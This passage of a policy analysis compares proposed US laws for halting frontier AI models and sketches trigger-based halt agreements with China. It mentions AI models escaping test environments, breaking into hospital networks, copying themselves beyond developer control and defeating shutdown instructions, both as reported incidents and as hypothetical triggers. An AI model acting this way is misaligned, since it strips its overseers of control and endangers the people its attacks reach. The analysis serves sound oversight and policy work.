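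Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules. But the bill excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within thirty days of discovery. A developer whose off switch failed in an emergency could try to use that clause, which would defeat much of the bill's purpose.

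The bill would not help the president in the imagined crisis, because the secretary needs an incident that has already happened.

### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the government act on a forecast. The bill, written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would mostly require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside checks. Section 8 adds an emergency power, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* singles out as unique.

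Under section 8, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

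The word "development" matters most for the imagined crisis. The secretary could stop the training run without finding a foreign threat or foreign property, and without waiting for the president to declare an emergency. The order would also fall into the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power strongest.

The company could still argue that the bill doesn't cover an unfinished model. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a run might not have reached that number when the order arrived. The sponsors probably meant to cover unfinished models, because the definition of a developer includes a company that has only begun such training. But that definition depends on a cross-reference to a subsection that does not exist. Congress would need to fix the wording, because a company facing an overnight halt would challenge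 it in court.

The secretary can start with a provisional order, which is based on a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait. The company then has ten days to request a hearing, and the department has thirty days from the request to hold one and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard.

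A final order requires a written finding and lasts ninety days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. may review an order, and generally only after the order becomes final. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never decide whether the evidence had justified it. The bill preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly preserve a claim that a particular order punishes a company for its speech, the kind Anthropic won before Judge Lin. Courts usually read such limits on review narrowly, but the developer could lose weeks arguing about it.

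Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not enforce an action taken outside it, and the developer could sue. A president who used IEEPA or the Defense Production Act for that purpose would be defying Congress. But the clause applies only when catastrophic risk is the government's reason for acting. An official could try to avoid it by citing a different reason, such as the risk that Chinese military intelligence would obtain a model, which the Commerce Department cited in June. The developer would then have to prove that this was not the real reason.

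The clause would not cover a long halt agreed with China to slow AI development generally, because such a halt would not rest on an imminent risk from one company's model. The secretary also could not use section 8 to carry out the agreement, because each order needs a finding about a particular model, and the agreement would not be evidence that any model is dangerous.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That list does not include emergency shutdowns, so California could probably still adopt the shutdown power that Governor Newsom has proposed.

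A company that violates an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

### A ban and a testing programme

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want Congress to act before an emergency. Their bill, which Sanders announced on September 3, would permanently ban superintelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had written rules for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who violated the ban or the pause could get up to twenty years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death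 penalty", which normally means losing the legal right to exist.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. It includes any system that matches human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Several models already on sale arguably meet that test, so a court could read a ban meant for future technology as an order to withdraw existing products.

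Sanders and Casar would also make it American policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence worldwide. Their domestic ban would help a president more than this policy statement, because it would provide the domestic law that a halt agreement with China needs.

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Energy Department for testing, and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would ban releasing a model, including as a free download, unless its developer complies. The penalty would be at least $1 million a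 day. The department would also prepare containment plans and propose options for permanent oversight, "including potential nationalization". The bill includes no emergency power to stop a model's training.

| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred outside testing | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | No limit | Petition to the secretary, and the D.C. Circuit |
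| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce, after consulting a new under secretary | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Departmental hearing, then the district court in Washington |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None needed | Congress, then a new agency | Permanent ban; pause until the agency has rules | None described in the sponsors' summary |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release of a model above 10^26 operations without taking part in testing | Energy Department | Until the developer complies; the programme ends after seven years unless renewed | Ordinary federal lawsuits |

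### One incident under the two House bills

Suppose a company large enough to be covered by both bills is testing a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations. On a Monday evening, the model escapes the test environment and starts breaking into hospital networks. The company's engineers notice at 9 p.m.

| Time | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 9 p.m. Monday | The company should be able to stop the model, and has 15 days to report the incident | The company has 24 hours to tell the police, because lives are at risk, and 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department |
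| Midnight, when a hospital alerts the government | CISA must establish that a covered incident has occurred, and officials must reach the commerce secretary and the intelligence director | The commerce secretary must judge whether the attack threatens enough casualties or damage, and whether there is time to hear the company first |
| 3 a.m. Tuesday, when the order arrives | The company must carry it out, save the model's weights and activity records, and warn users where it can | The order binds the company at once, and can stop further training as well as use |
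| 3 a.m. Thursday | Deadline for asking the secretary to reconsider, while the order stays in force | The company may still request a hearing or apply to have the order lifted |
| 3 a.m. Friday | The secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline | Congressional committees must have a copy of the order |
| The following Tuesday | If the secretary has not answered the company's petition, the answer is no | The company has three more days to request a hearing |
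| Day 45 | The order continues | The order lapses unless the secretary has made it final |
| Day 60 | Last day to petition the D.C. Circuit | Any final order is in force and open to review in court |

Under either bill, the government might not know about the attack on the first night unless the company or a victim called. The earlier deadline, for telling the police, would be Tuesday evening.

The company's best argument under the Kill Switch Act would be that no covered incident occurred because the model escaped during a test. The government would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as work in "a controlled environment", and that a hospital's network is not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the same dispute would have arisen over the Hugging Face break-in. Congress could settle the dispute by amending the bill to state that a test ends when the model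 escapes.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report that break-in. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a loss of control is reportable even if nobody is hurt, but the government can act only on much larger dangers. An intrusion into one company's systems falls far short of $1 billion in damage, so the government would have had to base an order on what the models might do next.

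The bills also differ in how soon a court can review an order and how long the order can last. A company under a Kill Switch order could petition the D.C. Circuit right away, but if it lost, the order could last indefinitely. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company might wait more than a month for court review, but the order would end unless the secretary kept justifying it. Congress could combine the earlier review with orders that expire unless the secretary keeps justifying them.

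### Emergency lending as a model

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act is an emergency power that Congress designed in advance. Since 1932, it has let the Fed lend to borrowers other than banks, its usual customers, in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed used it on September 16, 2008, to offer the insurer AIG a loan of up to $85 billion, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which got no rescue, filed for bankruptcy.

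Many members of Congress disliked the Fed choosing which companies to save. In 2010 Congress kept the Fed's emergency lending power but tightened its limits. The Fed may now lend only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, and it must exclude insolvent borrowers and take enough security to protect taxpayers. Five members of its board must vote for a programme, the treasury secretary must approve it, and Congress must receive a report within seven days. In March 2020, as COVID-19 shut businesses, the Fed announced half a dozen programmes within about a week. Officials still argued about terms, but they knew who could decide and which loans were forbidden.

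Congress has never defined "unusual and exigent", so the Fed's board decides when it can use the power. The limits of the power can also be unclear. In 2015 a judge held that the Fed had lacked authority to demand almost 80% of AIG's shares in return for its loan. An appeals court set that ruling aside two years later because the shareholder who had sued was not entitled to bring the claim.

The FRONTIER Act's numerical trigger is less precise than it looks, because the secretary would have to estimate fifty casualties before any harm had happened, for a technology with a short history. The Fed also has advantages that an AI official would lack. Its examiners know the banks' accounts before a crisis begins, and its borrowers want the loans, whereas a developer would fight a halt.

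Congress could more usefully copy Section 13(3)'s rule about who decides. Both House bills leave the decision to one cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss. Section 13(3) requires several board members to agree, but if some cannot be reached, as few as two available members can act if they are unanimous. A similar rule for AI would make a false alarm or an order issued for political reasons less likely, and would delay a response by at most the time it takes to make a few phone calls.

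### Plans and drills

A statute can give officials the power to stop a model without preparing them to use that power. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined the government's readiness using three scenarios: a model that escapes control while automating AI research, a foreign theft of model weights, and users who get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first, the company's safety staff fear that the model will soon hack its way out of its research environment (OpenAI's models left a test environment two years later). Some employees want to alert the government but do not know whom to call.

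The federal National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks at the time. Wasil and colleagues recommended an AI emergency response unit, a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with company employees, and inspectors based inside the companies. They also wanted written plans that specify what triggers each response, and regular drills to test them.

CISA held its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, with other agencies and technology companies, and published a guide to sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. Both mainly concerned attacks on AI systems, but a model acting against its own developer raises different problems. A drill could test whether officials can reach each other at night and whether a company can disable a model without disrupting the hospitals that use it.

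The FRONTIER Act would give the government more information by requiring developers to report incidents and regularly summarise the risks from models they use internally. It would do less to provide the staff to act on that information. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill mentions the new under secretary for AI security only in a definition and makes no provision for a staff. The post also objects that the under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it as algorithms improve.

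### The objections and the sponsors' answers

**Lost competitiveness** is Republican leaders' most common objection. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose "our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Obernolte answers that the FRONTIER Act applies only to the most advanced models and would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Moran says that AI should keep advancing under human control.

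Johnson's argument is strong against the Sanders–Casar pause, which would stop every American developer whether or not China reciprocated. It is much weaker against an order that stops one model after an incident while the company's rivals continue their work.

**False alarms** are likely because officials will often have to act before the evidence is complete. The FRONTIER Act provides for a hearing, expiry dates and a duty to lift an order once the danger has passed. These safeguards shorten a mistaken order but do not compensate the company for it. The bill would also have weakened Anthropic's main defence in June, which was that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes public information only if it is available from a source other than an AI model.

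Sanders told the Senate that the experts' fears may prove misplaced, but he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

**Political misuse** worries critics on the right. The headline of a Townhall commentary, Charles (2026), *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, says the Kill Switch Act lets the government shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the power, since the secretary must identify an incident and choose a proportionate response. But AI models often do things their developers did not intend, and a hostile secretary could treat a fairly ordinary malfunction as a loss-of-control scenario.

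Trahan argues that the FRONTIER Act would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". The bill only partly supports this claim. The secretary must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones, so the public might not be officially told of a 45-day halt. The bill would also put the commerce secretary in charge, and Howard Lutnick, who holds that post, did not explain the June restrictions in his letter.

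**Harm to users** gets the least attention in the bills. Hospitals, banks and software companies may rely on a model that the government turns off overnight. The Kill Switch Act requires CISA to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and companies to warn users where practicable. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary restrict only certain uses or customers, but does not require anyone to weigh what other users would lose. Neither bill provides compensation for users' losses.

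### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The outgoing Congress has moved slowly. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues.

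The new majority will not be enough to enact its bills, because they will still need sixty votes in the Senate and Trump could veto them. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He signed the accord two weeks later, but has not endorsed any of the four bills.

The **Kill Switch Act** has gained the most from the election. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu is the new chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the session ends. There is very little time for that, but in January he will have more influence over which bills reach the floor, and a short bill with a Republican co-sponsor could be added to a larger one that Trump needs.

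The **FRONTIER Act** has sponsors from both parties and was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has cited Trahan's work on the bill as an example of his party's efforts on AI. Democrats may object more to the bill's limits on state law than to its emergency power. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

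The **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** has a sponsor from each party, and Hawley presents it as a firmer version of the testing the administration already does informally. Developers would resist the requirement to hand over model weights, and the president, who insisted in June that testing stay voluntary, would have to change his mind.

The **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** has the least chance of becoming law under Trump. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill has not moved since reaching the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and that Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. His December speech calling AI a national emergency had no legal effect, and no vote followed. Sanders is due to lead the Senate's health, education and labour committee again, so he could hold hearings on AI, but the Commerce Committee would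 still decide whether his bill advances.

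## International responses agreed before a crisis

The shutdown bills in Congress would let an official stop an American model, but a Chinese company could go on training a similar one. A president who wanted both to stop would have to negotiate with Beijing during the emergency. The two governments could instead negotiate before a crisis and sign an agreement that requires little of either until a condition fixed in advance, called a trigger, is met.

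An agreement on how to respond to a future crisis has to specify the warning sign, who verifies it, what each state must then do and for how long, and how the response ends. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included such a mechanism, called snapback. A party that believed Iran was seriously breaking its commitments could notify the United Nations Security Council. Thirty days later, the UN's old sanctions would return unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

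The 2015 Iran nuclear deal provided for detailed inspections, but a complaint from one party was enough to start snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions, whatever the inspectors had found. When the Trump administration tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, most Security Council members replied that the United States no longer had the right. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

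### The Chatham House proposal

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding limits on frontier AI are close to impossible in normal times. The United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. A crisis might briefly change both positions. The paper examines the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concludes that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and monitoring.

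Chatham House wants governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements. Negotiators would settle the core terms in advance, including the main obligations and the approach to compliance. The rest would be divided into modules, so that governments could choose the ones that fitted the crisis. Existing bodies would handle as much of the enforcement as possible. Crossing an agreed "red line" would trigger specific steps, such as reporting a threat. Each government would also need domestic emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions, allow temporary restrictions on AI systems, and remain subject to the courts.

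China has begun domestic planning for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, finds no federal plan in the United States for an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

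Chatham House's main precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of climate-warming coolants under the Montreal Protocol. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to agree, and once they were, the talks moved quickly. But the Senate did not approve the amendment until September 2022. A draft prepared in advance can shorten a negotiation with China, but it gives the president no authority over an American company. Congress would also have to consent before the crisis for the president to have that authority.

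### Miotti's draft treaty

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, published an early version of the idea in 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes regulating AI systems starting at 10^21 computing operations and permanently banning those above 10^24. Governments would review the ban's threshold at least once a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later chose the same 10^24 level for its own draft.

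Article IV, on emergencies, requires each country to develop a plan for quickly detecting and halting dangerous development, for example by stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the cap. The plan must also cover models already in use, which a government might contain by cutting off customers' online access. Countries must test their plans regularly, which would expose practical problems such as an official being unable to reach the data centre at night.

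The draft's verification provisions are much more limited. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate "in good faith" to create an agency that could check them. Until that agency existed, each government would mostly judge its own companies. Article IV also does not require one country to stop when another's model gets out of control, so it would not produce the mutual halt that the president in the imagined crisis wants.

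### Trade deals and the promise of a quick vote

Congress has dealt with a similar problem in trade. Foreign governments are reluctant to make their best offers if Congress can rewrite the deal afterwards, while Congress does not want to approve terms it has never seen. Its compromise is trade promotion authority, which in its modern form dates from the Trade Act of 1974. Under the latest version, passed in 2015, the procedure was:

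1. Congress wrote its negotiating objectives into a statute with an expiry date.
2. The president notified Congress 90 days before starting talks and consulted members during them.
3. The president gave another 90 days' notice before signing, and published the text at least 60 days before signing.
4. After signing, the president sent Congress a bill to approve the agreement and make the necessary changes to American law.
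5. Both chambers had to vote within 90 days of session, by simple majority and without amendments or a filibuster.

Congress approved 17 trade agreements between 1979 and July 2021, when trade promotion authority expired. All but one went through this kind of procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority*. Congress has eventually approved every agreement that a president submitted under the procedure.

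However, the promised vote is not guaranteed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) notes that each chamber keeps its constitutional right to change its own rules. In April 2008, George W. Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia against the wishes of House leaders, and two days later the House voted 224–195 to suspend the timetable for voting on it. Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011.

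This procedure would also be too slow for an overnight halt, because the notice periods alone take months. Another power in the same laws suits an emergency better. The 2015 act let the president agree with other governments to cut many tariffs by up to half and put the cuts into effect by proclamation, after notifying Congress but without a later vote. The Congressional Research Service reports that Trump used this power for agreements with Japan in 2019 and the European Union in 2020. Congress had consented in advance to any deal within a numerical limit. A law on AI could do the same for agreed halts lasting up to a set number of days.

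### Nuclear cooperation and the review period

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act governs agreements that let American companies export reactors and nuclear fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025) classifies them as congressional-executive agreements, although Congress usually does not vote to approve them.

Congress has listed nine conditions for nuclear cooperation agreements with countries that are not recognised nuclear powers. For instance, the partner must accept permanent safeguards on what it receives and promise not to use it for weapons. The president negotiates the agreement, determines in writing that it poses no unreasonable risk to American security, and sends it to Congress with an assessment of whether it could help spread nuclear weapons. The president then consults two committees for 30 days, after which Congress has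 60 days to review the agreement. Days during some long recesses don't count, and the count restarts if Congress ends its session before the period is over.

If the agreement meets every condition, it can take effect after the review unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. If the president has exempted it from any condition, it can take effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution in favour.

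That default helped Trump's nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, which he sent to Congress on August 24, 2026. The Arms Control Association, in *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), objected that the deal does not require the most intrusive international inspections and leaves a path to enriching uranium. Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* that on December 8 the Senate voted 50 to 49 to block a resolution against it, with one Democrat absent after a stroke. If the opponents had won, they would still have needed the House to pass the resolution, and then two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI expected the agreement to take effect in December, though the next Congress could make it hard to carry out.

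Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act also requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to a country if the president finds that that country has materially broken its agreement with Washington. The same applies if the president finds that a country outside the recognised nuclear powers has exploded a nuclear device. The president can waive the cut-off on security grounds, and Congress then has 60 days to pass a joint resolution against the waiver. But a president who values the relationship may be slow to make either finding.

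Congress has applied this system strictly to China. Ronald Reagan submitted a nuclear agreement with Beijing in 1985, and Congress barred exports under it until the president certified that China would use them peacefully. Congress suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. Bill Clinton made the certifications in January 1998, and the agreement became usable that March. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask which conditions Congress might add to an AI agreement after they had signed it.

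### Hotlines and incident notices

A president can set up the communications for a trigger agreement without waiting for Congress. The 1963 hotline with Moscow was the first of several such arrangements. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. In 1988 they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Both agreements took effect on signature, without a vote in Congress.

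The Cold War agreements concerned the governments' own weapons, so the president could order the armed forces to report what had happened. A promise to warn China about AI incidents would be different because most of the information about a frontier model belongs to its developer. A president could promise to pass on what the government knew, but that might be very little. Miotti's draft treaty would therefore add a channel for developers to the leaders' hotline and require developers to share evidence of dangerous development. In the United States, that duty would need a statute with reporting rules like those in the FRONTIER Act.

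A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. On February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could fail in the same way unless they agree on who answers, how fast, and what they must disclose. Just Security points to an existing 24-hour network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but that network serves only law enforcement in member countries, and China is not a member.

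### An illustration: a thirty-day mutual halt

The following agreement is only an example of how the parts might work together. This section compares it with Miotti's draft, which has different provisions on the same questions.

| Part | Miotti's draft | Illustrative agreement with China |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Dangerous development, such as a training run crossing 10^24 operations | A frontier model copies itself beyond its developer's control, or defeats an instruction to shut down, outside a closed test |
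| Verification | Each state, until the parties create an agency | Two named officials in each country, after the governments exchange evidence |
| Response | Each state stops the run or contains the model | Both states halt all training runs above 10^26 operations |
| Duration | The cap is permanent | Thirty days |
| End | An agency may lift the cap if it finds that such systems can be safe | Expiry, unless both governments extend; earlier if both agree that the danger has passed, or if either finds that the other has resumed |

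On the American side, the process would begin long before the emergency:

1. **In calm conditions,** Congress passes a statute that approves in advance any agreement with China within these limits, and makes it a crime for a company to defy a halt. The president signs the agreement and sends it to Congress, which has sixty days to object before it takes effect.
2. **On the first night,** the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence sign a finding that the trigger has occurred. The president sends the evidence to Beijing through the incident channel. Once two Chinese officials have signed a matching finding, both halts begin at the same hour.
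3. **By day 10,** the president gives Congress the evidence, in secret where necessary, and a resolution to extend the halt goes to both chambers.
4. **By day 25,** both chambers vote on it, without amendments or a filibuster.
5. **On day 30,** the halt ends unless Congress has approved an extension of up to ninety days.

The first thirty days work like the tariff power, since Congress has already agreed to anything within the limit. The extension follows the rule for exempted nuclear agreements, which take effect only if Congress approves them. The text would also have to end the international obligation on day 30 unless both governments renew it. Otherwise a failed Senate vote would put the United States in breach.

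The imagined crisis would not yet meet this trigger, because the advisers only predict that the developers will lose control. Congress could add a second trigger, such as a model failing an agreed test during training. That would make the law more useful to the president but give both governments more to argue about.

### Delegating too much

Members of Congress have reason to be wary of consenting in advance. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Introduces Bill to Reassert Congressional Authority Over International Trade* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in July 2026 to restore congressional control over trade. The bill would eliminate or narrow presidents' current tariff powers and require Congress to approve binding trade agreements. A critic could say that the AI statute repeats the mistake Wyden wants to correct.

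For more than two centuries, courts have accepted laws that take effect only when a specified condition is met. In 1810, during the Napoleonic Wars, Congress provided that if either Britain or France stopped interfering with American shipping and the other did not follow within three months, trade restrictions would return against the other. The president would announce whether a country had complied. James Madison proclaimed that France had, and the Supreme Court upheld the revived restrictions on Britain in *The Brig Aurora* (1813), holding that Congress may bring a law back into force conditionally.

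Even justices who want stricter limits on delegation accept this principle. In a 2019 dissent that Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas joined, Justice Gorsuch wrote that once Congress has set a rule for private conduct, it may make the rule's application depend on facts that the executive finds. A statute that bans training runs above 10^26 operations for thirty days after a model escapes fits that description well. A statute that lets the president halt training whenever AI threatens the country would be much easier to challenge in court.

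Some proposals would put an international body in charge. The lawyer Jon Truby wants a UN-backed framework with crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. If such a body could trigger a halt on its own, an American company would argue that foreigners were making law for it. Requiring the signatures of two American officials largely avoids that problem.

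### Disputed evidence

Madison's proclamation also shows how a trigger can go wrong. He relied on a letter in which Napoleon's foreign minister said that France had revoked its decrees against neutral shipping. France kept seizing American ships, while the United States cut off imports from Britain. By June 1812, the United States and Britain were at war.

The evidence about an AI model could be even harder to judge. Anthropic and the American government spent more than two weeks on the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, even though they were examining the same model. A Chinese official would see only what the American government chose to share, and might suspect a trick to slow Chinese developers. American officials would suspect the same of a Chinese warning, probably more strongly, because the country that is behind loses less from a pause.

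Chatham House recommends joint investigations and a larger role for national AI safety institutes, which already test models together. It acknowledges that governments rarely persuade everyone about the cause of a crisis, and cites the continuing dispute over the origins of COVID-19. Triggers based on visible events would help limit such disputes, because investigators can look for copies of a model on other companies' servers, while experts can disagree about whether a model could escape until it does.

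Requiring both governments to sign protects each from a false alarm, but it also lets either one deny a real emergency. The agreement could reduce this risk by letting each government demand a 72-hour pause without the other's signature, perhaps once a year, while experts compare the evidence. A mistaken demand would delay every developer by three days, and a government that used its demand tactically would have none left for a real emergency.

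### A partner who does not stop

Under a nuclear agreement, the United States can withhold reactors and fuel that its partner wants, but in a mutual halt on AI training, each country controls its own training runs. China could announce a halt and continue training in secret. No American agency can verify even where the most powerful chips are, according to The Future Society, so neither government could easily check the other's assurances.

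The halt's short duration is the best protection against cheating. If China cheated for all thirty days, its developers would gain about a month, which a president might accept in order to deal with an escaped model. A year of undetected cheating could decide which country leads in AI. Longer halts therefore need more inspection. Congress could rely on ordinary intelligence gathering when approving the first thirty days, and require monitoring inside data centres before granting an extension.

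The statute could also include a cut-off like the one in section 129, suspending exports of advanced chips if the president found that China had resumed training. A bill on digital trade agreements takes a similar approach, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It would give Congress a period to block an agreement and let the government suspend a partner's benefits after a violation. The threat of suspending chip exports would be modest, since Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they can already buy under licence.

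Releasing American companies from a mutual halt as soon as China violates it creates a different danger, because the model that prompted the halt may be American and still out of control. Congress could avoid this by keeping the halt separate from a domestic order to shut down the dangerous model. The halt on other companies' runs would end if China violated it, but the shutdown order would stay in force until the model was safe.
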